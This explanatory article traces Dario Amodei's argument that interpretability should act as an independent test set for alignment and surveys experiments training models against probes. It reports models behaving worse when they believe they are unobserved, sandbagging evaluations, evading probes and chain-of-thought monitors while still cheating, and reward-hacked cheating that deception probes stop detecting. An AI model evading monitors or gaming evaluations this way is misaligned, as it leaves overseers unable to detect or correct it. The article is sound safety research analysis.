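# Dario Amodei on keeping interpretability out of training as an independent check on alignment

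## What did Dario Amodei say about interpretability and training?

Dario Amodei, the chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, thinks interpretability, the study of what happens inside an AI model, should work like a test set for alignment, kept separate from training so that it can catch training's failures. He concludes that developers should not train models on interpretability findings, because a model could then learn to pass the inspection without becoming better aligned. He discussed the idea with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel in August 2023, returned to it in another interview in November 2024, and gave the fullest version in a footnote to an April 2025 essay.

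### Background

A language model such as Anthropic's Claude is a very large collection of numbers, called weights, together with a fixed procedure for turning one text into more text. Training adjusts the weights to reduce the loss, a number that is high when the model's output is far from what the developer wanted. An algorithm works out which small change to each weight would lower the loss, makes those changes, and repeats the process. The model first learns to predict the next word in a huge body of text. Developers then train it further towards the behaviour they want, for instance by reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), where people's judgements of its answers supply a reward. Nobody writes the mechanism that produces the behaviour. In *The Urgency of Interpretability* (April 2025), Amodei quotes his co-founder Chris Olah, who pioneered much of interpretability research,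 as saying that such systems are "grown more than they are built".

Alignment means how far a model's aims and behaviour match what its developers intend, including in situations they have not tested. Those untested situations are the difficulty, because ordinary training scores only the model's outputs in the situations that come up, and two models with different internal workings can earn the same score. One may be honest everywhere and the other only where its training rewarded honesty, yet they look alike in conversation. Amodei compares looking for deceit by talking to a model to asking someone whether they are a terrorist. You may learn something from the answer, but you would not rely on it.

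Models can also notice when they are being tested. In *The Adolescence of Technology*, Amodei (2026) reports that Claude Sonnet 4.5 noticed this during some of Anthropic's pre-release alignment evaluations. When the company's interpretability researchers altered a test model's internal state so that it believed it was not being observed, it behaved worse.

Interpretability approaches the problem by examining a model's internals. While a model processes text, it computes many intermediate numbers, called activations, and a developer can record all of them. But it isn't clear what the numbers mean just from looking at them, as Anthropic explained when introducing some of its research.

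A probe is a simple tool for interpreting activations. A researcher runs the model on a batch of honest statements and a batch of dishonest ones, records the activations, and trains a small classifier to tell the two batches apart. The classifier can then score new activations for dishonesty, but it doesn't show how the model computes that property. Mechanistic interpretability studies the computation itself. Researchers look for features, which are patterns of activation that correspond to a concept, and for circuits, which are chains of features that activate one another. Amodei's example is the question "What is the capital of the state containing Dallas?" A "Dallas" feature triggers a "Texas" feature, and "Texas" together with "capital" triggers "Austin".

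Interpretability tools can detect things that a model never writes down. Anthropic describes one such tool, the natural language autoencoder, which translates activations into plain words. It found signs that a model was aware of being tested in transcripts where the model rarely said so. This is why people are interested in using interpretability for audits, in which they check a finished or nearly finished model for hidden aims or unwanted behaviour.

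The other half of Amodei's analogy comes from the common machine learning practice of dividing data into training, validation and test sets. The model learns from the training set. Researchers use the validation set, often more than once, to choose between versions of the model. They hold back the test set until the end, then use it to estimate how well the chosen version will do on data it hasn't been tuned to. If they use the test set to train the model or choose a version, the estimate will be too optimistic, like an exam score when the questions have leaked.

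### The August 2023 interview

About 47 minutes into *The hidden pattern behind every AI breakthrough*, published on 8 August 2023, Patel asked what alignment does mechanically, such as whether training locks a benevolent character into the model or disables deceptive circuits. Amodei replied that nobody knows. He said the methods then in use all involved some kind of fine-tuning (further training of an existing model), which left the worrying knowledge and abilities in place and taught the model not to output them. He could not say whether this was a fatal flaw or unavoidable.

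Patel then asked what Anthropic would have seen if interpretability had succeeded and it had looked inside Claude 4 and been satisfied. Amodei said it was too early to know. He said developers could align models well enough for the tasks of the time, but could not tell whether a more powerful model, or the same model in a different situation, would still be aligned. An oracle that could scan a model and predict what it would do in every situation would make the problem much easier, he added, and mechanistic interpretability was the closest thing to one, though "not anywhere near up to the task yet".

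Amodei compared alignment methods, taken together, to an "extended training set" and interpretability to the "extended test set". Passing an ordinary test set shows what the model did on those examples. Amodei wanted to learn what a model can do, and what it will do, beyond any test that has been run. He called interpretability "more like an X-ray of the model than modification of the model" and said that this was true of nothing else, even in principle. Taken literally, that goes too far, since an ordinary behavioural test does not modify the model either. His case depends on both the fact that interpretability leaves the model unchanged and the possibility that it can show what the model would do in untested situations.

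The rule follows a few sentences later: "we should never train for interpretability because that's taking away that advantage."

"Train for interpretability" could mean designing or training models to be easier for people to read, or it could mean using the readings of an interpretability tool in the loss or reward that changes the model. Amodei's stated reason for objecting fits the second meaning, because he wants to keep interpretability useful as a test, and a developer loses that advantage by optimising on the results. If a probe's dishonesty score goes into the loss, for example, each training step pushes the weights towards whatever lowers the score, which need not be honesty. His 2025 wording, "train or optimize on interpretability outputs", removes the ambiguity. In the same essay he observes that nothing in training optimises models to be legible to humans, but he gives this as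 a reason the work is hard, not as something to preserve.

Amodei also described a lesser danger of the same kind. Developers who never train on interpretability readings can still look at them, change something, look again, and slowly fit the model to the readings by hand. He likened this to consulting a validation set too often before running the test set. He thought it worth worrying about but much weaker, "manual pressure rather than automated pressure". His rule therefore allowed developers to act on what they see. He wanted training and testing set up so that the model is not optimising against the test. He expected no guarantee from this, and he warned that there are "lots of stupid ways to do this where you fool yourself".

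Amodei used the MRI analogy, which his later writing made familiar, only in his next answer, to address a different doubt. Patel offered an analogy he called tortured, in which an economist sends colleagues to study how restaurants, tourism and bakeries work, and after they report back, nobody can say whether a recession is coming. Interpretability researchers had worked out a few small mechanisms in small models, such as the one for modular arithmetic, and Patel asked how that would ever add up to knowing whether a model wants to kill us.

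Amodei said that this was the right question to ask. He used "the X-ray or the MRI analogy" to explain that the hope was to examine a model's broad features, not to understand every detail. Such an examination might show that the model's internal state and plans differ sharply from what it presents to the outside, or that far too much of its computation goes into what looks like destructive and manipulative work. He added that an MRI scan can predict, better than chance, whether a person is a psychopath. He said that a neuroscientist who studied this had looked at his own scan and discovered that he was one, which surprised nobody who knew him. Amodei told the story loosely and from memory, using it to illustrate his fear of a model that is charming on the surface and "very dark on the inside".

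In this passage, Amodei uses the X-ray comparison to argue for keeping readings out of training, because an X-ray inspects without altering. He uses the MRI comparison to claim that a coarse picture can be informative. The X-ray is the main image in the 2023 passage, and the words about models that appear aligned without being so come from the 2025 essay, so it is inaccurate to say that Amodei proposed in 2023 an MRI for catching models that merely appear aligned.

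In the MRI answer, Amodei also made an assumption that the whole scheme depends on. He suspected that for models trained in the normal way, up to just above human level, we can assume the internal structure "is not intentionally optimizing against us", but he wanted people to check this. He could imagine a superintelligent model that shapes its own cognition, or a training process that hides things without the model intending it. Training on the interpretability readings would be a direct way to make the assumption false, though Amodei did not draw this connection himself.

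Patel's last question on the subject was whether an empirical approach is good enough, or whether safety needs something closer to a mathematical proof. Amodei did not ask for a proof, but he did not think it was enough to compare scans of dangerous models with scans of other models. He wanted to understand the underlying circuits. A probe fitted to labelled examples, used on its own, seems similar to the kind of evidence he considered insufficient. He ended by referring Patel to Olah, who he said would have better thoughts on the subject than he did.

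### From "never" to "very hesitant"

Amodei gave a shorter version a little over an hour into his interview with the podcaster Lex Fridman (*Transcript for Dario Amodei*, November 2024). They were discussing Anthropic's AI Safety Levels, which the company uses to decide what precautions a model needs. Amodei said that models at the fourth level may be clever enough to "sandbag" tests, doing badly on purpose to seem less capable. Developers would then need evidence from some mechanism "not as easily corrupted as what the model says". He named interpretability and hidden chains of thought (the reasoning a model writes out before its answer).

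Fridman hoped that the model would have no access to these techniques. Amodei answered that you can of course "hook up the mechanistic interpretability to the model itself", but that "you've lost it as a reliable indicator of the model state" if you do. "Hook up" covers training on the readings, but it could also cover showing a model its own readings, which is closer to what Fridman had raised. Amodei ended by returning to training, saying that you generally want to preserve interpretability as a test set "separate from the training process". In 2023 he had said "never" rather than "generally", and this time he left out the point about looking too often. About ten minutes later he argued that building a box to hold an unaligned model is the wrong approach, and that it is better to have a loop in which developers look inside, verify properties and iterate.

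By April 2025, Amodei's main analogy for interpretability was the MRI. In *The Urgency of Interpretability*, he describes a "brain scan" for models, which he was willing to bet would be possible within five to ten years. Developers would use it as a doctor uses an MRI, to diagnose a disease, prescribe a drug, and then scan again to check the treatment's progress. In footnote 8, attached to this comparison, he writes that interpretability should function like the test set for alignment, and techniques such as RLHF like the training set. He calls interpretability an "independent check" that the training process has not contaminated, since training might "incentivize models to appear aligned without being so".

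Amodei says developers "should be very hesitant to directly train or optimize on interpretability outputs" in production, because doing so destroys the independence of the signal. By outputs he means features or concepts, and circuits. He also says developers should not use the diagnostic too many times in one production run to inform changes to training, because each use leaks a little information about the test into the training process, though far more slowly than direct training would. This restates the 2023 worry about looking at the X-ray too often in terms of information.

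The first is weaker than its 2023 counterpart in two ways. "Never" has become "very hesitant", and the advice now concerns production models, the "official, high-stakes" ones that a company means to release. Training an experimental model against a probe as research would have broken the 2023 rule as he stated it, but it does not go against the footnote.

Amodei does not comment on the change, so it is hard to say how much his view shifted. One statement is an off-the-cuff remark and the other is a written text that many people at Anthropic had commented on in draft, so some softening would be expected even if he had not changed his mind. His reasoning has not softened. In 2025 he still writes that training on the outputs "destroys" their independence. Perhaps he had come to think that a developer might sometimes have good reason to accept that loss, but he gives no example.

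### 2026

In *The Adolescence of Technology*, Amodei still treats interpretability as an independent check but leaves out the rule about keeping it out of training. Interpretability is the second of four defences he lists against AI systems that act against human wishes. He is fairly optimistic about Anthropic's method of training Claude on a written constitution, but he wants safety "in several different, independent ways", and looking inside the model is one of them. He compares this to opening a watch that ticks normally and finding a part about to fail. He reports that Anthropic had begun to use mechanistic interpretability in audits of new models before release, to look for deception, scheming, power-seeking and a tendency to behave differently when being evaluated.

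He also writes that constitutional training and interpretability are most powerful together, in "a back-and-forth process" of improving the training and then testing for problems. This is consistent with the 2025 footnote as long as there are few rounds and people, rather than an optimiser, use the findings to change the training. He sets neither limit in the essay. He also neither repeats nor retracts, in its text or notes, his position that developers should keep interpretability readings out of the training loss.

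His other public statements of the year lean towards economics and policy. Patel's *We are near the end of the exponential*, a second long interview from early 2026, has no chapter on alignment or interpretability. In June, Amodei called in *Policy on the AI Exponential* for mandatory testing of the largest models by qualified third parties, with loss of control among the four risks to test for. Such testing is a check independent of the company, whereas the footnote concerned a check independent of the training process. In September, Amodei (2026) argued in *We Must Pace the Frontier* for slowing the growth of capabilities so that work on preventing risks can keep up. In November, Amodei (2026) wrote in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that whether people lose control of a model depends on how carefully its developers train it, on "how well we can look inside it", and on whether they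 hold it back when something looks wrong.

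## Why would a test of alignment stop working once a model is trained on it?

A clean scan is evidence of alignment only because a misaligned model would probably have failed it. Suppose, for illustration, that a scan for dishonesty passes every honest model and wrongly passes a dishonest one 10% of the time. A developer who initially thinks a model is equally likely to be honest or dishonest should be about 91% confident that it is honest after it passes. If something makes dishonest models pass nearly as often as honest ones, a pass leaves the developer at about 50%.

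A probe that detects dishonesty can stop working once its score is part of a model's training loss. The model can lower the score by becoming less dishonest, or by staying just as dishonest but representing this with a different pattern of activations that the probe never learned to recognise. Training can reward either change because the loss includes the probe's score rather than a direct measure of dishonesty.

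Whether training makes a model honest or only hides its dishonesty from the probe depends on the rest of the loss. If the people rating the model's answers prefer flattering falsehoods to unwelcome truths, the model loses reward by becoming honest, but may lose none if the probe just stops detecting its dishonesty. So the pressure to hide a trait is strongest where ordinary training encourages the trait, which is where a developer most needs an independent check. The model can learn to hide a trait without knowing about the probe or wanting to fool anyone, because the training algorithm favors any change that lowers the loss.

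A test that stops working once a model is trained on it is an example of Goodhart's law, usually stated as "when a measure becomes a target, it stops being a good measure." Developers have long rewarded models for honest-sounding answers, so those answers are already weak evidence of honesty. Interpretability readings are better evidence partly because training has not optimised for them.

Training a model on the scan's readings may really make it more honest, but the developer can no longer use that scan to find out whether it did.

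### Who raised the worry before Amodei?

Interpretability researchers were discussing this problem at least five years before the 2023 interview. In *The Building Blocks of Interpretability* (2018), Olah and colleagues pointed out that essentially all their techniques were differentiable, so a training algorithm can work backwards through them to adjust a model. They hoped that human feedback on how a model reaches its decisions would teach it to make them "for the right reasons". They also warned, in brackets, that optimising a model to look right in their interface "may lead to the model fooling us". Their acknowledgements thank Amodei, among others, for conversations about interpretability and safety, but that doesn't settle who had the idea first.

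Evan Hubinger's *Chris Olah's views on AGI safety* (2019), which Olah called "pretty accurate", ranks four ways in which interpretability could help. Auditing ranks first because it gives developers a "mulligan", or second try. They inspect the finished model and, if it has learned the wrong thing, throw it out and start over. Feedback during training ranks third, and Hubinger compares it to asking students to show their work. He warns that it could produce a model that only looks transparent, but he also sees a huge benefit in steering training away from models that nobody can interpret. He doesn't discuss how the feedback would affect the audit.

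Eliezer Yudkowsky makes the argument most bluntly in item 27 of *AGI Ruin* (2022), his list of reasons to expect advanced AI to be lethal. He argues that training a model against a detector of bad thoughts partly improves its thinking and partly makes its bad thoughts harder to detect. He does not say how large each effect is, which a developer would want to know before deciding whether to train a model this way.

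Neel Nanda (2022), in *A Longlist of Theories of Impact for Interpretability*, included putting interpretability tools in the loss function among the ways the field might reduce risk. Ideally, a model couldn't "Goodhart" the tool, meaning satisfy it without being aligned. More modestly, doing so would be hard enough to tilt training towards aligned thinking. Nanda, who stressed that he was not speaking for Anthropic, doubted that the tools would keep working under training pressure and was much keener on using them to audit trained models. He reasoned that a model gets no feedback on how it represents its thoughts internally, so even one whose outward deception is flawless might be easy to catch by examining its internals. Similarly, he would have no clue how to think deceptive thoughts that mind-reading aliens would miss. Training a model on the tools' readings would give it that feedback.

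Others in a discussion group that Nanda ran took the opposite view. They argued that only a sophisticated deceiver could evade the tool, and that a model would have to become a crude deceiver first. A penalty applied early might therefore prevent sophisticated deception from developing at all. This is a serious argument against Amodei's rule, but it holds only if the tool is part of the training loss before any sophisticated deception has developed and reliably catches the crude kind.

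Amodei does not say where he got the idea. He seems to have added the comparison with a test set, and with it a second, slower way the evidence can become unreliable.

### How do training on a scan and looking at it differ?

In the fast route, interpretability readings are part of the loss or the reward, so they shape every update. A reward carries less detail than a loss, perhaps one number for a whole answer, but the process is still automatic and repeats many times.

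In the slow route, people look at the readings, change the training and look again. If each look returns only pass or fail, k looks give at most k bits of information, because there are only 2<sup>k</sup> possible sequences of results. *Generalization in Adaptive Data Analysis and Holdout Reuse* (Dwork, Feldman and colleagues, 2015) uses this kind of count to give a guarantee for held-out data. If any analysis fixed in advance has a probability β of giving a misleading result, then an analysis chosen after seeing k bits of earlier results has a probability of at most 2<sup>k</sup>β. With β at one in a million, ten looks raise this limit to about one in a thousand. After twenty looks the limit is above 100%, so it no longer guarantees anything.

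That is a worst case, and the real harm is usually much smaller. But real scans return more than one bit. Developers can learn a good deal about which parts of the model the tool checks from a report that names suspicious features and circuits.

A test can become less reliable even if developers never train on it and only use it to pass or fail models. Suppose a scan misses a misaligned model 10% of the time, and developers keep retraining until a version passes. If every version is misaligned and the misses are independent, the chance that one has passed is 10% after one scan, 41% after five and 88% after twenty. The developers will probably end up with a misaligned model that passed the scan.

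The example is harsh because it assumes that retraining never works. If half the versions are aligned, and aligned versions always pass, the first version to pass has a 91% chance of being aligned, however many failed before it. Matt MacDermott (2025), in *Validating against a misalignment detector is very different*, uses this difference to distinguish rejecting models that fail a test from training them to pass it. Rejection is like asking passers-by to translate a French phrase and paying the first who can, who will probably be a French speaker. Training is like putting up a poster that announces the phrase and the prize. People who speak no French can then look up the translation on the way, so the test no longer picks out French speakers. MacDermott concedes that rejection achieves little when aligned models are rare and the detector is weak. If 1% of models are aligned, and they are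 only twice as likely to pass as misaligned ones, a model that passes has about a 2% chance of being aligned.

Developers will not know which of these situations they are in. A long run of failures is evidence that their method seldom produces an aligned model, so a pass on the twentieth scan deserves much less trust than a pass on the first. The versions are also unlikely to be independent. If each is a small modification of the last, a scan that caught the first will probably catch the next, and 88% is too high. But 88% could be too low if developers use the details of each failure to decide what to change, because they may be moving the model towards problems the scan can't detect.

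### How quickly does reuse spoil an ordinary test set?

A held-out test can become unreliable quickly when it is reused systematically. Dwork and colleagues simulated an analyst with 10,000 training examples, 10,000 held-out examples and 10,000 variables of random noise. The labels were also random, so no classifier could have a true accuracy above 50%. The analyst kept the variables that correlated with the labels in the same direction in both sets, combined the 500 strongest into a classifier, and tested it on the same held-out data. It scored over 63% because the analyst had already used that data to choose the variables.

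Human researchers seem to do much less harm. In *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?* (2019), Recht, Roelofs and colleagues studied CIFAR-10 and ImageNet, two collections of labelled images on which researchers had been competing for almost a decade, often tuning their models directly on the test images. They built new test sets, following the original procedures as closely as they could. Accuracy was 3 to 15 percentage points lower on the new CIFAR-10 test set and 11 to 14 points lower on the new ImageNet one, which looks like the damage one would expect from reusing the original tests.

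But the ranking of the models hardly changed, and each point gained on the old test came with more than a point on the new one (about 1.7 on CIFAR-10 and 1.1 on ImageNet). The newest models lost less accuracy than older ones, whereas they should have lost the most if years of tuning had fitted models to the old images. Recht and colleagues attribute the drop to slightly harder images, since changing how they selected the pictures for ImageNet moved average accuracy by about 14 points. They could not rule out that reusing the old test had contributed a similar amount to every model's drop.

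*Rip van Winkle's Razor* (2021) cites a follow-up study of about a hundred contests on Kaggle, a site for machine learning competitions, that also found little sign of substantial overfitting to the test data. In *Overtuning in Hyperparameter Optimization* (2025), which studies choosing a model's settings by repeated validation, about 60% of runs showed no harm from this kind of overfitting.

These results support Amodei's view that looking at a test's results undermines the test much less than training on them, but they are only partly reassuring about interpretability scans. Recht and colleagues suggest that one possible reason the test held up is that researchers tried only a narrow range of similar models, so they had few chances to find one that did well on the test and badly elsewhere. Training directly on a scan's reading searches a much wider range of models. ImageNet's old test also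 overstated how well models would do on the new images, even though it ranked them in nearly the right order. A developer deciding whether to release a model needs to know whether it is safe, and a correct ranking only shows how it compares with other models.

### Can developers scan, fix and scan again?

Amodei wants developers to scan their models repeatedly, as his doctor comparison and the loop he described to Fridman show. He evidently saw the tension, because a footnote to the doctor comparison warns against looking too often, but he doesn't say how many times is too many. The comparison makes repeated scanning look safer than it is, because developers can train many versions of a model and release the first whose scan looks clean, which a doctor can't do with a patient.

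It would help if developers decided before training how many times they could look at the scan's results. Dwork and colleagues designed something similar for held-out data. Their algorithm confirms a result when the training and held-out data roughly agree, gives a deliberately noisy figure when they don't, and stops returning results after a set number of disagreements. In the coin-flip experiment, it prevented the false 63%. The equivalent for a scan might be a separate team that reports only pass or fail, but developers would then lose the diagnosis, which is much of the reason for wanting a scan.

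Developers could also consult some probes freely during training and save a different method for the final audit. This is similar to textbook advice on test sets. In *Patterns, predictions, and actions* (2021), Moritz Hardt and Benjamin Recht say that a test set should ideally stay in a "vault" until the analysis is over. *Dive into Deep Learning* (2021) suggests keeping several test sets and turning each into a validation set after it has been used for testing. Saving a method for the audit only works if it has different blind spots from the probes used during training, and two probes fitted to the same examples probably share many blind spots.

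Amodei's limit applies to "one production run", which leaves open how much scans of one generation of models can influence the training of the next. If a company keeps the training methods that gave clean scans last year, it has used those scans to shape this year's model.

### Where does the test-set comparison break down?

Researchers can count a model's mistakes on a test set of pictures because someone has labelled each picture. They can't check a scan's results in the same way, because nobody knows independently whether the model is honest. They can plant a known fault and see whether the scan finds it, but a fault that arises by itself may look different. The forum post *Calibrating alignment evals* points out that a 97% pass rate means very different things depending on whether the evaluation catches 60% or 99% of problems.

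A test set is also a sample from a larger population, which lets statisticians calculate how far the score is likely to be off. A scan examines the features that researchers happen to have found, in one model, on texts they chose. There is no obvious population behind it, so nobody knows β and the 2<sup>k</sup>β limit can't be calculated for a scan. The k-bit count still shows why it is safer to look less often and in less detail, but not how much looking is safe.

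A probe that training has made unreliable also needs a different repair from a test whose questions have leaked. A researcher can fix the leaked test by writing new questions of the same kind, and the new score will be sound. But if training has changed how a model represents dishonesty so that a probe no longer detects it, running the same probe on new texts won't help, because the fault is in the probe. The developer needs a new probe or a different kind of tool, and some reason to think the training hasn't made that one unreliable too.

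## What happens when models are trained on their own internals?

In *The Most Forbidden Technique* (2025), Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes a newsletter on AI, tells developers to train a model only on its final output, and never on the method that produced the output or on what an interpretability technique shows about that method. His reason is essentially Amodei's, and his ban is as strict as Amodei's 2023 "never".

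Mowshowitz was responding to an OpenAI study in which researchers penalised a model whenever a monitor found signs of cheating in its chain of thought. A little of this training helped, but with more, the model kept cheating in ways the monitor no longer caught, and OpenAI advised developers against applying strong pressure of this kind.

That study was about text a model writes, but the ban also covers activations. Researchers have since trained several models against probes, and the results only partly support the ban.

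### Frozen and updated probes

In *Alignment via Training Against Probes Without Losing Monitorability* (September 2026), researchers in Zurich and Tübingen used probe scores as the only alignment signal. They chose three fairly small models that already misbehaved. Two would help with harmful requests: Mistral 7B Instruct, which has no built-in moderation, and a copy of Llama 3 8B Instruct that the researchers had modified to stop refusing. The third, Qwen3-14B, often contradicts its own stated beliefs when a prompt pressures it to.

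At each training step the model answered a small batch of prompts, and a probe scored the activations behind each token (a word or part of a word) of its answers. The training algorithm then adjusted the model to lower a loss with two parts:

loss = probe loss + β × KL divergence

The probe gives each token a score z, which is positive if the token looks harmful or dishonest. With a single probe, the penalty for that token is max(0, 1 + z). A score of 2 gives a penalty of 3, a score of −0.5 gives 0.5, and a score of −1 or lower gives 0. The KL divergence measures how far the model's word probabilities on ordinary requests have moved from the original model's. Penalizing it discourages the model from lowering its probe scores in ways that damage its other abilities. The weight on this term, β, was 4 or 16 depending on the model.

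In some runs the researchers used a frozen probe, which they fitted once and did not change. In others they used an updated probe, which they adjusted after every change to the model to fit its new activations on the same labelled examples. They also compared single probes with groups of 16, in which a detection by any one probe counted as a detection by the group.

The frozen probes failed as Amodei's argument predicts. The probe loss fell to zero, but the models' StrongREJECT scores stayed above 0.40 for every type of probe. StrongREJECT rates how much real help an answer gives with a harmful request, on a scale from 0 to 1. The activations for harmful and benign answers had shifted together until the probe classified both as benign.

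Updated probes changed the models' behavior, lowering their harmfulness scores much further, and the improvement was hard to undo. A standard method for removing refusals raised the ordinary Llama model's harmfulness score from 0.09 to 0.76, but it raised these models' scores by at most 0.07.

Qwen3-14B also became more honest on MASK, a benchmark that tests whether pressure makes a model contradict the answers it gives when asked plainly. Its honesty score rose from 0.47 to between 0.63 and 0.75, depending on the type of probe, with little or no loss of general ability. When asked for an article proving that *Tyrannosaurus rex* never existed, the original model invented whistleblowers and a declassified memo, while the trained model replied that there was no credible evidence for the idea.

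The researchers then fitted new probes to the finished models to see whether anyone could still audit them. They scored the probes by AUROC, the chance that a probe ranks a random harmful example above a random benign one, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. The new probes reached 0.85 to 0.90 for harmfulness and 0.98 to 0.99 for dishonesty, about the same as probes on the original models. *Probe-based Fine-tuning for reducing Toxicity* (Wehner and Fritz, 2025) had reported a similar result for toxic language.

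The harmfulness result looks less impressive once you read the answers. At most 1% of them openly refused. When asked how to make a bomb, the Llama model said that a "bomb" is an exceptionally tasty dish and gave a recipe for chicken fajitas. Many other answers, especially Mistral's, were broken or repetitive text. The probe loss penalises what looks harmful but gives no signal about what a good answer would be. The honesty training did not have this problem, and its answers stayed coherent.

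Training also lasted only 30 to 50 steps, and the researchers leave open whether the results would survive stronger optimisation.

The final check is also weaker than a real audit because it used the same kind of tool as the training probes and labelled examples from the same source. The researchers tried other sources with mostly similar results, but on the MASK prompts a dishonesty probe scored only 0.73 before training and about 0.70 after, so it was never much use there.

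New probes also detected harmfulness just as well after the frozen-probe training, which left the models harmful. A high AUROC therefore shows that an auditor could still build a detector, but not that the model has improved. The researchers could tell which models had improved by grading their answers. An auditor looking for deception that doesn't show in the answers couldn't do that, and might have no labelled examples either.

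### Goodfire's hallucination experiment

The interpretability company Goodfire published a more elaborate experiment in February 2026. In *Features as Rewards*, Prasad, Watts and colleagues (2026) trained Google's Gemma-3-12B-IT to make fewer false factual claims (hallucinations). A pair of probes picks out claims in the model's answer that are probably false. The model then keeps, retracts or corrects each one. Another probe scores the retraction or correction, and that score goes into the reward.

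In this experiment, both the reward probes and the model they read are frozen. Gemma writes the text, but the probes read the activations of a frozen copy of the original model as it processes that text. The model in training therefore can't earn more reward by rearranging its own activations. It could still learn to write text that misleads the probes, so the researchers also made the reward depend on whether the text was legible and on topic.

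The headline result is 58% fewer hallucinations, but only 10 of those percentage points came from the trained model making fewer false claims by itself. Another 35 came from inserting corrections into the answer while the model was still writing, which made the rest of the answer more accurate, and 13 came from the corrections fixing individual claims. The system also chose the best of 32 attempts at each correction. An untrained Gemma with the same monitoring and inserted corrections had very roughly 31% fewer hallucinations, so a good part of the 58% doesn't depend on training.

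The 10-point improvement still seems real. The trained model made as many factual claims as before, about 63 per answer, so it had not just become vaguer. The reward probes also worked about as well on the trained model's own activations as on the frozen copy's. Prasad and colleagues conclude that learning the behaviour was easier for the model than evading the probe, and accept that further optimisation might change this.

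However, hallucination is a favourable case because a grader with web search can check factual claims, while no such check exists for hidden deception. The researchers used this kind of grader to label examples for the probes and to judge the final result.

### Can developers train with some tools and test with others?

Goodfire wants to go much further. In *Intentionally designing the future of AI* (2026), its chief scientist, Tom McGrath, proposes "intentional design", which uses interpretability during training to see what a model is learning from each example and keep only what the developer wants. If the examples are maths problems solved in pirate slang, ordinary training teaches both the maths and the slang, but McGrath wants the model to learn only the maths. He says that blocking the slang fails because the model learns it another way, and he prefers methods that don't work against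 the training algorithm.

McGrath accepts that this is in "real tension" with Amodei's plan to use interpretability as a test set. He suggests training with one set of tools and testing with another. Training tools have to use little compute because they run constantly, while a test before release can be slow and thorough. He would train with tools such as sparse autoencoders, which break activations into features, and reserve tools such as activation oracles, which are models that answer questions about another model's activations, for the test.

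He also concedes the plan's main weakness, which is that the most successful tools so far share an assumption about how models represent concepts, so training that defeats one may defeat the others. He has more hope for activation oracles because they can pick up a wider range of patterns. The September experiment slightly supports the idea that training against one kind of tool can leave another working. Simple linear probes could still read models trained against groups of non-linear probes, but both kinds of probe had learned from the same labelled examples.

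Critics worried that Goodfire would sell such methods to the companies building the most capable models. Nanda, who had been sceptical of training on interpretability tools in 2022, defended the research in February 2026. *Should We Train Against (CoT) Monitors?* (2026) quotes his warning against "an isolated demand for rigor", a standard that people apply to one practice but not to similar ones. He argues that all alignment training optimises some imperfect stand-in for what developers want, and he sees no fundamental reason to allow training on a model's answers but forbid training on its internals.

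Commenters on LessWrong, the forum where Nanda posted this, replied that training on internals is different. A developer who trains on answers can still inspect the chain of thought, and one who trains on both can still inspect the internals, but one who also trains on the internals has nothing left to check. Nanda answered that there are many tools for inspecting internals. If linear probes break, non-linear ones may still work, and if all probes break, activation oracles may still work.

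They also disagreed about who had the burden of proof. One commenter expected companies to adopt any method that seemed to stop cheating, unless somebody had already shown that it ruined their detectors. Nanda thought this would be easy to show if it were true, and that finding out was a reason to do the research. He added that leading companies were unlikely to try the method soon because putting probes into their training systems would be so much trouble, but a commenter estimated that the work would take a few days.

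The commenter may have been closer to the truth. By July, Goodfire had announced a private beta of Silico, a training platform, and used it to reproduce the hallucination experiment, according to *The most forbidden technique is not always forbidden* (2026).

Both of these LessWrong posts reach conclusions close to McGrath's, but *The most forbidden technique is not always forbidden* notes that researchers don't yet know how correlated different monitors are. Until they do, a developer can't tell whether a reserved tool is independent.

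### Are refitted probes the greater danger?

Nanda guessed in February that refitting a probe regularly, say every 100 steps, was riskier than leaving it frozen. If a model learns to get past a frozen probe, he reasoned, a new probe can probably still read its internals. But a model trained against a regularly refitted probe might end up with internals that no simple probe can read. He added that refitting would, unfortunately, probably also make the training more effective.

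The September experiment supports most of this. Refitting the probe made the training work, and new probes could still detect harmfulness in models trained against frozen probes. But new probes did just as well after training against updated probes, so the extra danger did not appear. The one hint of it came when the researchers replaced the probe with one fitted from scratch after every step. Harmfulness then became harder to detect in some of the model's later layers, though not in the layers where detection worked best. Nanda expected the damage to come eventually, and a 50-step run is too short to rule that out.

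### Does it matter how the reading reaches the model?

Steven Byrnes (2026), in *In (highly contingent!) defense of interpretability-in-the-loop ML training*, agrees with Mowshowitz about today's language models but defends a different design, modelled on the brain. People can feel distress just from believing that a faraway friend is suffering, so he infers that the brain's reward system must be able to read beliefs. He thinks this reading stays useful because the brain, unlike a language model, stores beliefs and desires separately and updates them in different ways. The reading affects the reward, which changes what a person wants without directly changing the beliefs that the system reads.

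Byrnes soon added a correction. If the system happens to find a way of deceiving that doesn't set off the alarm, the reward will reinforce that behaviour. His design therefore removes only the direct pressure to invent such plans. Goodfire's frozen copy has a similar strength and weakness, since training can't alter the activations that the probe uses but can still favour text that the probe happens to misclassify.

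Ordinary reinforcement learning also makes the link between the probe and the model less direct. *The most forbidden technique is not always forbidden* describes a proof of this by Taufeeque and colleagues, in *The Obfuscation Atlas*. Including a probe's score in the reward makes some answers more likely and others less, but unlike in the September experiment, the algorithm doesn't work backwards through the probe, so it doesn't directly push the model to disguise its activations. One of Nanda's commenters nevertheless expected rewards to be worse, because evasion learned that way might work against more probes.

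The results so far seem to depend on how easily the model can earn its reward honestly. Taufeeque and colleagues found that models were more likely to end up honest when training penalised them more heavily for setting off the probe and for drifting from the original model. In Goodfire's experiment, the model could always admit that it wasn't sure. But when Gupta and Jenner rewarded models for the behaviour that a probe was meant to detect, some models learned to evade the probe.

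Taufeeque and colleagues also found that keeping probes out of training doesn't guarantee that they will keep working. They trained a model on coding tasks where cheating increased the reward, without using a probe to calculate that reward. Afterwards, the AUROC of general deception probes on this cheating had dropped from about 0.99 to between 0.38 and 0.66, even for probes fitted after the training. The model had apparently come to represent this kind of cheating as honest. A new probe fitted to examples of this cheating detected it perfectly, but an auditor would have to know what kind of cheating to look for.

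### Are chains of thought a special case?

Mowshowitz's ban treats chains of thought and activations alike, but *The most forbidden technique is not always forbidden* argues that developers should be more reluctant to train on chains of thought than on activations. After training on activations, developers can still check the model with new probes, or with probes they held back that were fitted to other data or other layers. But if a model stops writing down part of its reasoning, no monitor that reads the chain of thought will find that part. People can also read a chain of thought directly, which they can't do with activations.

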